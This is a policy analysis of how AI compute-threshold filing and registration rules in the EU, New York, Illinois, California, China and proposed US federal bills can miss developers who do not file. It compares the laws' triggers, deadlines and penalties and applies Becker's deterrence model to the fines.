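# AI training rules that rely on developers to file, and the problem of developers who do not

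## How filing rules work and whom they can miss

Companies build large AI models through training runs, in which thousands of chips work together, usually for weeks or months, to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output for a given input) until the model fits a large body of data. Several governments now require the companies behind the largest runs to report to a public authority. Almost all of these rules rely on the developer to come forward. The authority learns about a model from the developer's filing, so if the developer doesn't file, the authority may have no reason to think a filing was due.

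Lawmakers decide who must file mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A compute threshold is the total above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, equal to about 53,000 of those chips running at full speed for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time, because chips in a large cluster do not reach their full rated speed. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

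Lawmakers care about what a model can do and what harm could follow, but nobody can measure either before the model exists. A developer can, however, estimate training compute before the run starts. Compute also tracks ability fairly well, since researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and how well it predicts unseen data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on these grounds as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests of a model's abilities would then determine what its developer must do next. They concede that compute is a crude proxy. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, and refinements after the main training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold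 increase in training compute would, so a model below the threshold may match one above it.

Another difficulty with filing rules is that only the developer knows precisely how much compute a training run uses, because it chooses the chips, the duration and the size of the model. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer can be confident of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main training begins. Outsiders have to infer the figure. A cloud company that rents out the chips can calculate the most that a customer could have computed, but that is only an upper bound on the size of any one run. Heim and Koessler count third-party verification among the merits of compute as a measure, but an authority cannot ask a third party to verify a run it has never heard of.

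### Notification, registration and licensing

A notification duty requires a developer to tell the authority about a model or training run, but lets it proceed without waiting for a reply. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will.

Registration puts a developer on a list, and a law can make being listed a condition of operating. The New York statute, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but does not list training runs. Once the company has filed and paid its share of the supervising office's costs, it may go ahead without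 waiting for approval. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a list of models instead of companies. Developers would have to register a model before releasing it to the public but, by design, would not need a licence.

Under a training licence, a developer could not begin a run until the authority granted permission. The United States has a similar rule for selling medicines. Sanger (2026) points out in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* that a drug company cannot approve its own drugs. Some systems combine filing and licensing. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's chemicals law, under which suppliers register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year and need special authorisation only for those of high concern.

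The difference between these duties matters considerably to a developer that files, because waiting for consent can delay the use of an expensive cluster. It does much less to solve the problem of developers that do not file, because licensing also relies on the developer to apply. If a developer does not apply, the authority does not know that the developer needs a licence.

### Two meanings of "voluntary"

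Filing is voluntary when no law requires it. US federal policy on frontier models has been largely voluntary since January 2025, when President Trump revoked an October 2023 order that had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a June 2026 order set up a programme for companies willing to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September is also voluntary and carries no penalties, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Sanger quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges in 2023, as saying that the people behind them already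 knew pledges alone would not be enough.

Companies can decline to take part in such schemes, but the government at least knows whom to ask. In June 2026, the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

Filing can also be compulsory in law but voluntary in practice if the authority does not know who owes the filing. It cannot send a reminder, set a deadline for a reply or open a case, so whether the form arrives depends on the developer alone. McKernon and colleagues described this sort of dependence in 2024, when they wrote that governments must rely on what developers choose to share. New York will soon face this problem. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) says the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The state may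 act against companies that fail to register, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The lack of an explanation matters mainly for companies that state officials have not thought of, since everyone expects OpenAI and Anthropic to register and would notice if they did not.

Making an optional scheme mandatory solves the first problem but not the second. Larger fines and stricter wording do not help much either, unless the authority has some other way to learn that the developer exists.

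### Five kinds of non-filer

A non-filer is a developer that owes a filing and has not made it. The reasons for not filing vary widely, as do the remedies.

Some developers do not know that they have to file. Erben and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, and report that the price of computing falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which would halve the cost in a little over two years. Firms that have never employed anyone to follow AI law can afford that. Suppose a software company takes an openly published general-purpose model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and trains it further with 3 × 10^24 of its own. Erben and colleagues would require notification once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold. But the company has spent only about $2 million on its own training, and may well think of itself as a user of AI rather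 than a developer.

Other developers know the law and conclude that it does not cover them. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, advises each company to write a memorandum on whether it is covered, recording its computing assumptions, its affiliates' revenue, its connections to New York and any exception it relies on. This is in effect self-attestation, and no official checks it beforehand. If the company concludes that it is not covered, the memorandum stays in its files. Honest developers can also reach different answers depending on which compute they count. Under a recital to the AI Act, the total includes compute used to fine-tune a model and to generate synthetic data for it, whereas Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the main training. A developer that used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for main training and 10^24 for fine-tuning would exceed the European threshold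 if fine-tuning is included, but not if only the main training counts.

A company that regulators know well can also hide a single training run. It might file for every model it sells but not for a larger one it trains for its own researchers. New York's register would not reveal the omission, because it lists companies, not runs. Erben and colleagues treat this separately from under-reporting, in which a company declares the run but understates the figure, and so at least gives the authority something to check.

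An unknown private group has no filing history. Its investors could, for example, rent chips from four cloud companies through four subsidiaries, train a single model across them and use it to trade. Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could escape checks on cloud records by splitting its work in this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's compliance, notes that inspections for hidden clusters also become harder as training across many small clusters becomes more successful.

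The last kind is a state project, such as a defence ministry training a model in a guarded facility on its own chips. If the ministry belongs to the regulator's own government, the law may exempt it or the regulator may lack the authority to make it file. If it belongs to a foreign government, the regulator can do little to enforce a domestic filing rule against it, and the matter falls to treaties and intelligence agencies.

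| Non-filer | Reminder | Penalty | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the duty | Works if it reaches the firm; general publicity can do this without a name | Weak, since the firm does not know it is at risk | Finds the firm, and a letter may then be enough |
| Reads the law as not covering it | Weak alone; guidance on the disputed point does more | Makes a doubtful reading more expensive | Brings out facts but leaves the legal question open |
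| Known company hiding one run | Tells it nothing new, though a direct question forces it to disclose or lie | Works if the company expects discovery | Works as an audit of sites the authority already knows |
| Unknown private group | Has no addressee | Works only through fear of discovery | The most direct way to reach it |
| State project | Little or no effect | Little or no effect | Inspections and satellite images may find the site; the response is then diplomatic |

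A single policy aimed at "evaders" would therefore threaten firms that only needed to be told about the rules, and it would also target groups that regulators have no way to contact. It is hard to say how many developers fall into each row, for the same reason that they are hard to regulate.

### The circular problem

Four regimes show how far a law can go in identifying the developers it covers: the AI Act together with its code of practice for general-purpose models; California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act; and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in September 2025. All four are circular at some point. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company, then demands information from it, then judges whether it has complied. Here, coverage depends on the company's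 training compute, the abilities of its models and how it uses them, but the regulator has no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law covers the company.

The problem is clearest in the federal bill, which would require covered developers to hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters themselves) when the Department of Energy asks. The department can use this power only on developers it can already identify. California keeps no register and leaves officials to work out who is covered. New York does better, since large developers have to identify themselves and the office publishes the list, which gives rivals, journalists and employees a chance to notice who is missing. However, the register covers only developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train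 a model above 10^26 FLOP and owe New York the incident and transparency reports that the National Law Review guide describes, without having to appear on any list. The AI Act's notification duty does not depend on revenue, and the Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative (designation), but only if it knows the model exists.

Regulators depend even more on developers' filings when a model is used only inside the company that built it. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it, and a regulator can learn from all of them. If the company keeps the model to itself, for example to automate its own research, those signals never appear. The two state laws go furthest in addressing this, as both require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks that arise from internal use. But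 the authority does not receive the test results behind the summaries, and neither law gives it a technical means of checking the summaries against those results. Both laws also require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

The European code calls for detailed reports on a model's abilities when the developer places it on the market. For a model kept inside the company, the Commission mainly sees a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, and it is disputable whether the Act covers such a model at all. The best argument that it does relies on another recital, which treats a model as being on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system to use. The federal bill defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying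 a non-compliant model has no effect on one that never leaves. The company would still have to cooperate with the department, but it could ignore that duty for years, and probably only an insider or a later release would reveal the model. McKernon and colleagues' main enforcement proposal, that businesses should have to check that the models they use are on the registry, has the same limit, because an internal model has no outside users to check it.

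Regulators can find some developers who do not file by using evidence from other sources. Erben and colleagues observe that few organisations at present have access to clusters large enough to train above the European threshold, and suggest that regulators keep a map of those clusters and their owners. Some of the information is public. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At full rated speed, that many chips would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about eight hours. A regulator can write to the owner of such a cluster and ask about its training without proof that it has trained anything. The map is much less useful for finding a group that rents its chips in small lots. About three quarters of data centres are also outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to check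 many of the answers.

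## Who must file, when and with what under current and proposed laws

A regulator writing to the owner of a large cluster needs a legal duty to ask about, and these duties vary considerably by jurisdiction. Besides the EU's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, three other measures are useful for comparison: Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026; China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023; and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives that would create a national register of developers.

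| Law or bill | Trigger | Who decides that it is met | Deadline | Contents of the filing | Penalty for not filing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP | The developer; the Commission can also designate a model | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
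| New York, General Business Law section 1428 | Model above 10^26 FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model; renewal every two years | Company names, offices, owners, contacts | $1,000 a day; the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million | The developer | Duty begins 1 January 2027 | Contacts and places of business | Up to $3 million per violation | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
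| California SB 53 | No registration duty (other duties use New York's thresholds) | Not applicable | None | None | None for failing to register | In force since January 2026 |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people | The provider and the internet regulator | In practice, before launch | Security assessment and details of the algorithm | Warning or order to correct, then suspension of the service | In force |
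| US FRONTIER Act, section 4(k) | Model above 10^26 FLOP, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | The developer | One year after enactment or 90 days after first qualifying, whichever is later; yearly renewal | Company names, offices, owners, contacts | $10,000 a day | Bill, not enacted; a lead sponsor is rewriting it |

### Notice about a model

Only the European duty requires a developer to report the training compute of a particular model. The duty applies to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text as amended to July 2026, requires the notice to include the information needed to show that the model meets this condition,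 so the Commission receives a figure it can test.

A developer that considers its model harmless must still file, but it can argue in the filing that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the model keeps its classification. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, because the Commission at least learns about the model.

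The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. Developers of smaller general-purpose models do not have to notify the Commission, but Erben and colleagues point out that these developers, too, must document the compute, training time and energy they used, and provide the record on request.

### Registers of companies

Under section 1428, in the New York State Senate's text, a privately held developer must file a statement about the company that names everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes hands or the reported information changes materially.

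None of the four listed items covers chips, data centres, compute or model names. A company could begin five runs above 10^26 FLOP in two years without changing its statement, provided its offices, owners and contacts stayed the same. However, the section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The supervising office might be able to use that phrase to ask for a list of runs without new legislation, although a developer could argue that the office may ask only for the listed items.

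A developer can train a model for months before the state's other required reports are due. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes transparency reports that developers publish before deploying a model and incident reports that they send within 72 hours.

Illinois's AI safety law places most of its obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the disclosure duty starts in January 2027, a year before the duties on safety frameworks and audits. The Daily Herald reports that the disclosure statement covers primary contacts and places of business, and that developers must pay fees towards the scheme's running costs.

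Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would require companies to file the names, addresses, owners and contacts on New York's list, which it copies almost word for word. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish the list of companies that had filed. The bill lacks New York's phrase about other required information, so the Under Secretary would have less room to ask about training.

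The bill also gives new entrants 90 days to file. Suppose it has been law for some years, and a company that already meets the revenue and spending tests begins its first run above 10^26 FLOP on 1 March. The bill treats a company as a frontier developer once it has started such a run, so the company would have until 30 May. A two-month run would have ended about a month before that deadline.

The FRONTIER Act's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, has since reworked it, but Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)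 reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the changes. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

One of the changes affects the state registers. The sponsors' original summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the bill would displace. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says that Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws survive, but that a December 2025 executive order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which also puts the registers at risk. If the registers survive, a developer might file nearly the same details in three states, and none of the three offices would learn when the developer's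 next training run begins.

### Rules without a developer register

California's lack of a register matters less because its officials can read New York's list once that state publishes it. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because the companies operate across the country. California's officials would still have to find for themselves any company that California law covers but that does no business in New York.

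China's filing duty applies to AI services offered to the public. A provider whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the duty works much like a licence to release. However, the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and they contain no compute threshold. A company could therefore train a model with 10^27 FLOP for its own engineers without filing, even though a public chatbot built on a far smaller model would need a filing.

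### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

For just under fifteen months, US policy required companies to report on training itself. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model weights and how they protected them, and give the results of safety tests.

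The order also required reports from companies that owned large clusters. Erben and colleagues give the threshold as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. At full rated speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Its owner had to report that it existed and where it was. A company that kept quiet about a training run might therefore still have appeared in the government's records as the owner of the machines. (Another part of the order dealt with the foreign customers of cloud providers.)

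The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. Since then, the White House's concerns have shifted from AI safety, such as whether a system acts on human values, to security threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which now governs federal policy on frontier models, reflects that change.

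The reports were required under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) counted that law among the more promising existing powers for overseeing AI, along with export controls and emergency economic powers. But it concluded that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. One reason to want a statute is that a president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day, as the revocation showed. New York's and Illinois's registers are harder to abolish, but they require much less from developers.

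### Developers above the threshold who need not register

The US registers also leave out some developers of very large models because of how they measure a company's finances. If three companies each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, each run would cost roughly $140 million at Erben and colleagues' estimate of about $7 million per 10^25 FLOP.

A research laboratory funded by investors, with $3 billion of AI spending and $20 million of revenue over three years, would not have to register in New York or under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. New York requires annual revenue above $500 million, and the bill requires more than $50 million over three years. A young AI company with annual sales of $300 million and $2 billion of AI spending over the three years would have to register under the federal bill but not in New York. An industrial group with $40 billion in annual revenue and $600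 million of AI spending over the same period would have to register in New York but not under the federal bill, because its AI spending is below $1 billion.

All three would have to notify the European Commission if they offered their models in the EU, because Article 52 has no revenue or spending test.

Lawmakers use revenue tests to spare small firms the cost of compliance, but the compute threshold already exempts many of them. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a model is no safer when its owner has not yet sold anything. Users and journalists are also least likely to notice a laboratory that has no products.

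The FRONTIER Act partly fixes this. It lowers the revenue test and adds a spending test, which brings in companies that spend heavily before their sales have grown. But a company must meet both tests. If meeting either one were enough, the research laboratory and the industrial group would both have to register. The Under Secretary could not make that change, because the bill lets the office raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

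The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill with a different purpose, also limits its coverage by cost and revenue. It would make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a system with no revenue would be exempt however much it cost to train.

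### When a developer knows that it will cross the threshold

The two-week period in Article 52 starts when the model meets the threshold, or earlier if the developer knows that it will. Developers learn this gradually, and Erben and colleagues list six moments at which a developer could be said to know.

A hypothetical example shows the difference between them. A company plans to train a model on 5,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed. The chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations a day and pass 10^25 FLOP on the 58th day. The timings in the table come from Erben and colleagues.

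| Moment | Usual timing | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | It will have 5,000 chips, but it has not settled how long to train or how many models to train on them |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The rough size of the model and its data; the run could take 50 days (8.6 × 10^24 FLOP) or 90 (1.6 × 10^25) |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Small trial models point to a run of 55 to 80 days (9.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25), though the method may still change |
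| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | It has fixed the design and reserved the chips for 70 days (1.2 × 10^25) |
| Start of training | Day 0 | It can measure how fast the chips really work |
| End of training | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The exact total |

Erben and colleagues favour notice at the fourth moment, when the developer commits its resources. At that point, the developer has a reliable estimate of the compute and has not yet used most of it. In the example, the company's estimated range still straddles the threshold during the scaling experiments, so a duty to file then would produce notices about models that never cross it. By the time training starts, the company has committed most of the money and a regulator can no longer raise a concern beforehand.

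The drawback is that the regulator gets little time to prepare. It is unclear how little, because the study gives several figures. In its list of the six moments, commitment comes between a few days and two weeks before training. In its summary, developers are sufficiently certain one to three weeks before, and its recommendation gives three to four weeks.

The differences matter because of the two-week deadline. If the company commits its chips on 1 March and starts training on 8 March, it can lawfully wait until 15 March, a week into training, to notify the Commission. If it commits four weeks ahead, on 8 February, the deadline falls on 22 February, two weeks before training starts.

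A company could also claim that it did not know until the model crossed the threshold. In the example, that happens on day 58, so the deadline would be day 72, two days after the run ends. A company that reserved its chips for 70 days would find this claim hard to defend, but the Act does not specify how certain a developer must be before it "knows". Erben and colleagues therefore ask regulators to define "reasonable certainty".

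Erben and colleagues also suggest what an early notice should contain: the number and type of chips, the share of their rated speed that the developer expects to use, the shortest and longest likely duration, and the method behind the estimate. A regulator could repeat the calculation from these figures. Because the model would not exist yet, the regulator could learn little about its dangers, and the developer would struggle to prove that it poses no systemic risk. They therefore recommend a short notice when the developer commits to training, a fuller one after training and another when the developer has finalised the model.

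### Training without a start date

The case for notice at commitment depends on developers planning a run, carrying it out and stopping. Some may instead move to continuous training, in which they keep updating an existing model and its compute accumulates with no clear beginning or end.

Suppose a company has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and is adding 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP each week. At that pace, the model will cross the European threshold in 12 weeks. The company might know this today, or it might say that it decides each week whether to continue and will know only at the end. Both answers are plausible, and they put the start of the two-week filing period almost three months apart.

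Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. If that period were six months, the company in the example would owe a notice at once, but if it were two months, the company could wait another four weeks. The Act sets no such period, so the Commission would have to choose one.

Heavy additional training of an existing model causes a milder version of the same problem. The developer already has a design and may need fewer trial runs, so several of the six moments shrink or disappear. It also has to decide whether it is still working on the same model. If each update counted as a new model with its own total, a company could use several times 10^25 FLOP without any single model reaching that amount. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding together the compute for the original run, later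 fine-tuning and other substantial modifications.

Continuous training hardly affects New York's register, because a company already on it has nothing to update. This is an advantage of registering companies, but it arises because the register collects no information about their training.

### Proposals for prior permission

Some proposals would require developers to get permission as well as file. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, proposed a training licence in its 2024 plan *A Narrow Path*. Before starting a training run above a compute threshold, a developer would have to apply to the regulator with the technical details of the run, the abilities it expected the model to have, and its arrangements for safety and for shutting the model down.

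The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would let developers train a covered model without approval but restrict its release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme and could not deploy the model, or release it as open source, unless they complied. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the models covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

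Newer US proposals differ in what a company would need permission to do. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two of them. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. A draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before developers used them, even internally. Under the draft, a federal body could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. Because compute is one of those inputs, the draft comes closer than the MONITOR Act to controlling training itself, though most of its measures would not apply for 18 months.

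Representative Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies. Under her framework, which is not yet a bill, Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced in September, goes further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version would forbid training at or above 10^25 FLOP until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. Both versions are in committee.

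No country appears to require a licence to train AI as of December 2026. Under the European, New York and Illinois rules, a company may train once it has filed. California requires no registration, and China's filing requirement covers services offered to the public.

The United States has come closest to licensing the release of models, though without a law. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks and White House economic official Ryan Baasch pushed for that wording. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which took them out of public use. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared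 it for wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That seems fair for releases, but nothing in the account suggests that a company needs approval before it trains a model.

### A register or a licence

Supporters of a minimal register can argue that it demands little of anyone. The developer fills in a form and carries on, and the authority does not have to decide whether an unbuilt model will be safe. A licensing authority would have to decide this for every applicant, and there could be many. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP, partly because regulators have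 limited staff.

Even a register raises staffing concerns. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists what else the same office would have to do: license independent safety assessors, review incident reports, revise the thresholds and advise on emergency orders. Reading applications for permission to train models would add considerably to that work.

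A register also gives officials less power to abuse than a licence does, because an official who only keeps a list has no approval to withhold. The Center for American Progress warns that a president who controls approvals could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. It wants any restriction on a model to follow public rules and be open to challenge in court. These safeguards would reduce the danger under a licence, though a company could win in court and still be delayed by a year.

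The argument for prior permission is mainly about timing. A developer can use a finished model internally, or a thief can steal it, before any authority has examined it. A register of companies gives the authority no occasion to intervene before then. Advocates can also cite developers' own warnings. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) recalls that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. If the risk is anywhere near that size, delaying a training run by a few weeks is a minor drawback.

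A licence also puts the burden on the developer, who must persuade the authority that the run should go ahead, whereas under a register the authority must find a reason to stop it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary could hardly make that finding about a run the developer had not reported.

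Critics of licensing reply that before training there is too little to judge. They are partly right, for the same reasons that early notices contain little information, but an authority could still judge the developer's plan and its understanding of its own methods. One way to do this, which Erben and colleagues mention, is to have developers predict how the finished model will score on tests. A developer whose predictions were inaccurate could face stricter conditions on its next training run. Continuous training is harder to license, because an authority would have to decide which of many small updates needed permission.

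A filing requirement can provide part of what people want from a licence. From January 2027, New York will forbid large developers to develop a frontier model without a current filing, so officials will be able to seek a penalty against an unregistered company without proving that its model is dangerous. A licence would also let officials refuse permission or impose conditions. Whether that power is worth the delay and the risk of favouritism depends on how likely officials are to spot a dangerous training run from its plans, which no authority has yet tried to do.

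A register of training runs would sit between the two. For each run above the threshold, a developer would state the site, the number of chips, the start date and the expected compute, and could then proceed. Executive Order 14110 called for something similar, and the notice that Erben and colleagues recommend for Europe would contain most of this information. Filing would take little extra work, since the developer needs the same figures to plan the run. The authority could also check the declaration against other records, such as a cloud provider's bills or the capacity of a known cluster, which it could not do with a list of owners and office addresses.

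## What a developer gains and risks by not filing

Filling in a form takes a developer very little effort, whether the form lists training runs or office addresses. The larger burdens come afterwards, because once an authority knows about a developer, it can ask questions, and the developer will find it harder to skip the audits, safety reports and fees that the law requires of a company its size. A developer that doesn't file avoids those burdens for as long as nobody notices, but risks a penalty if somebody does.

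### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, gives the standard economic account of such choices. Becker assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than the same time and money would bring elsewhere. Offenders need not have unusual motives, only different costs and benefits. The expected utility of an offence is

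EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the offender's income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment expressed as a sum of money, and U is utility, a measure of how much the offender values a given sum.

For a developer that does not file, the income from the offence is the cost it saves. If the developer cares only about its average financial result, the formula reduces to a simple comparison, and it files when

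C < p × F

C is the cost of filing and of the duties that follow, counting only what a developer would avoid by not filing. OpenAI would save almost nothing by not filing New York's form, because officials already know that it owes the other reports. The probability of detection, p, is the chance that an authority suspects the developer, pursues a case and imposes a penalty that survives in court. If an authority discovers 20% of the developers who don't file and wins half of its cases, p is 10%. F is the total penalty.

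In this simple version, doubling the fine deters as much as doubling the chance of detection. But Becker shows that cautious offenders respond more to the size of the punishment, while offenders who like risk respond more to its probability. The studies he cites of seven serious crimes in the United States found that probability usually had the larger effect. AI start-ups may resemble the offenders who like risk, since their investors expect most ventures to fail and a few to make fortunes. If so, better detection would deter them more than larger fines.

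Raising fines costs the government less than catching more developers. A 1% chance of a $1 billion fine and a 10% chance of a $100 million fine both cost a developer who doesn't file $10 million on average, but the authority needs far fewer investigators for the first. Becker suggests that this saving explains why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished harshly and convicted rarely. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive.

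### What the fines would achieve

Suppose compliance costs a developer $10 million a year (€10 million in Europe), and the developer receives the maximum penalty for not filing for one year.

| Penalty | Amount for one year | Detection probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| New York, $1,000 a day | $365,000 | Does not deter even at 100% |
| FRONTIER Act, $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | Does not deter even at 100% |
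| New York, daily fine plus penalties for four missing quarterly risk summaries | $10.4 million | Above 96% |
| EU, company with no turnover | €15 million | Above 67% |
| EU, company with $10 billion turnover | $300 million | Above 3.3% |
| FRONTIER Act, $1 million a day for one continuing violation | $365 million | Above 2.7% |

If the daily registration fines were the only penalties, a developer could admit everything, pay the fines and still be better off by about $9.6 million in New York and $6.4 million under the federal bill.

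The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a separate section of the same law, lets the attorney general sue a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a required document. If a court counted four missing quarterly summaries as one first violation and three later ones, the maximum penalty would be $10 million, with $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. The registration section allows the daily fine in addition. Even with both penalties, a developer would gain by not filing unless it were almost certain to be caught. A court could also award less than the maximum, because the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

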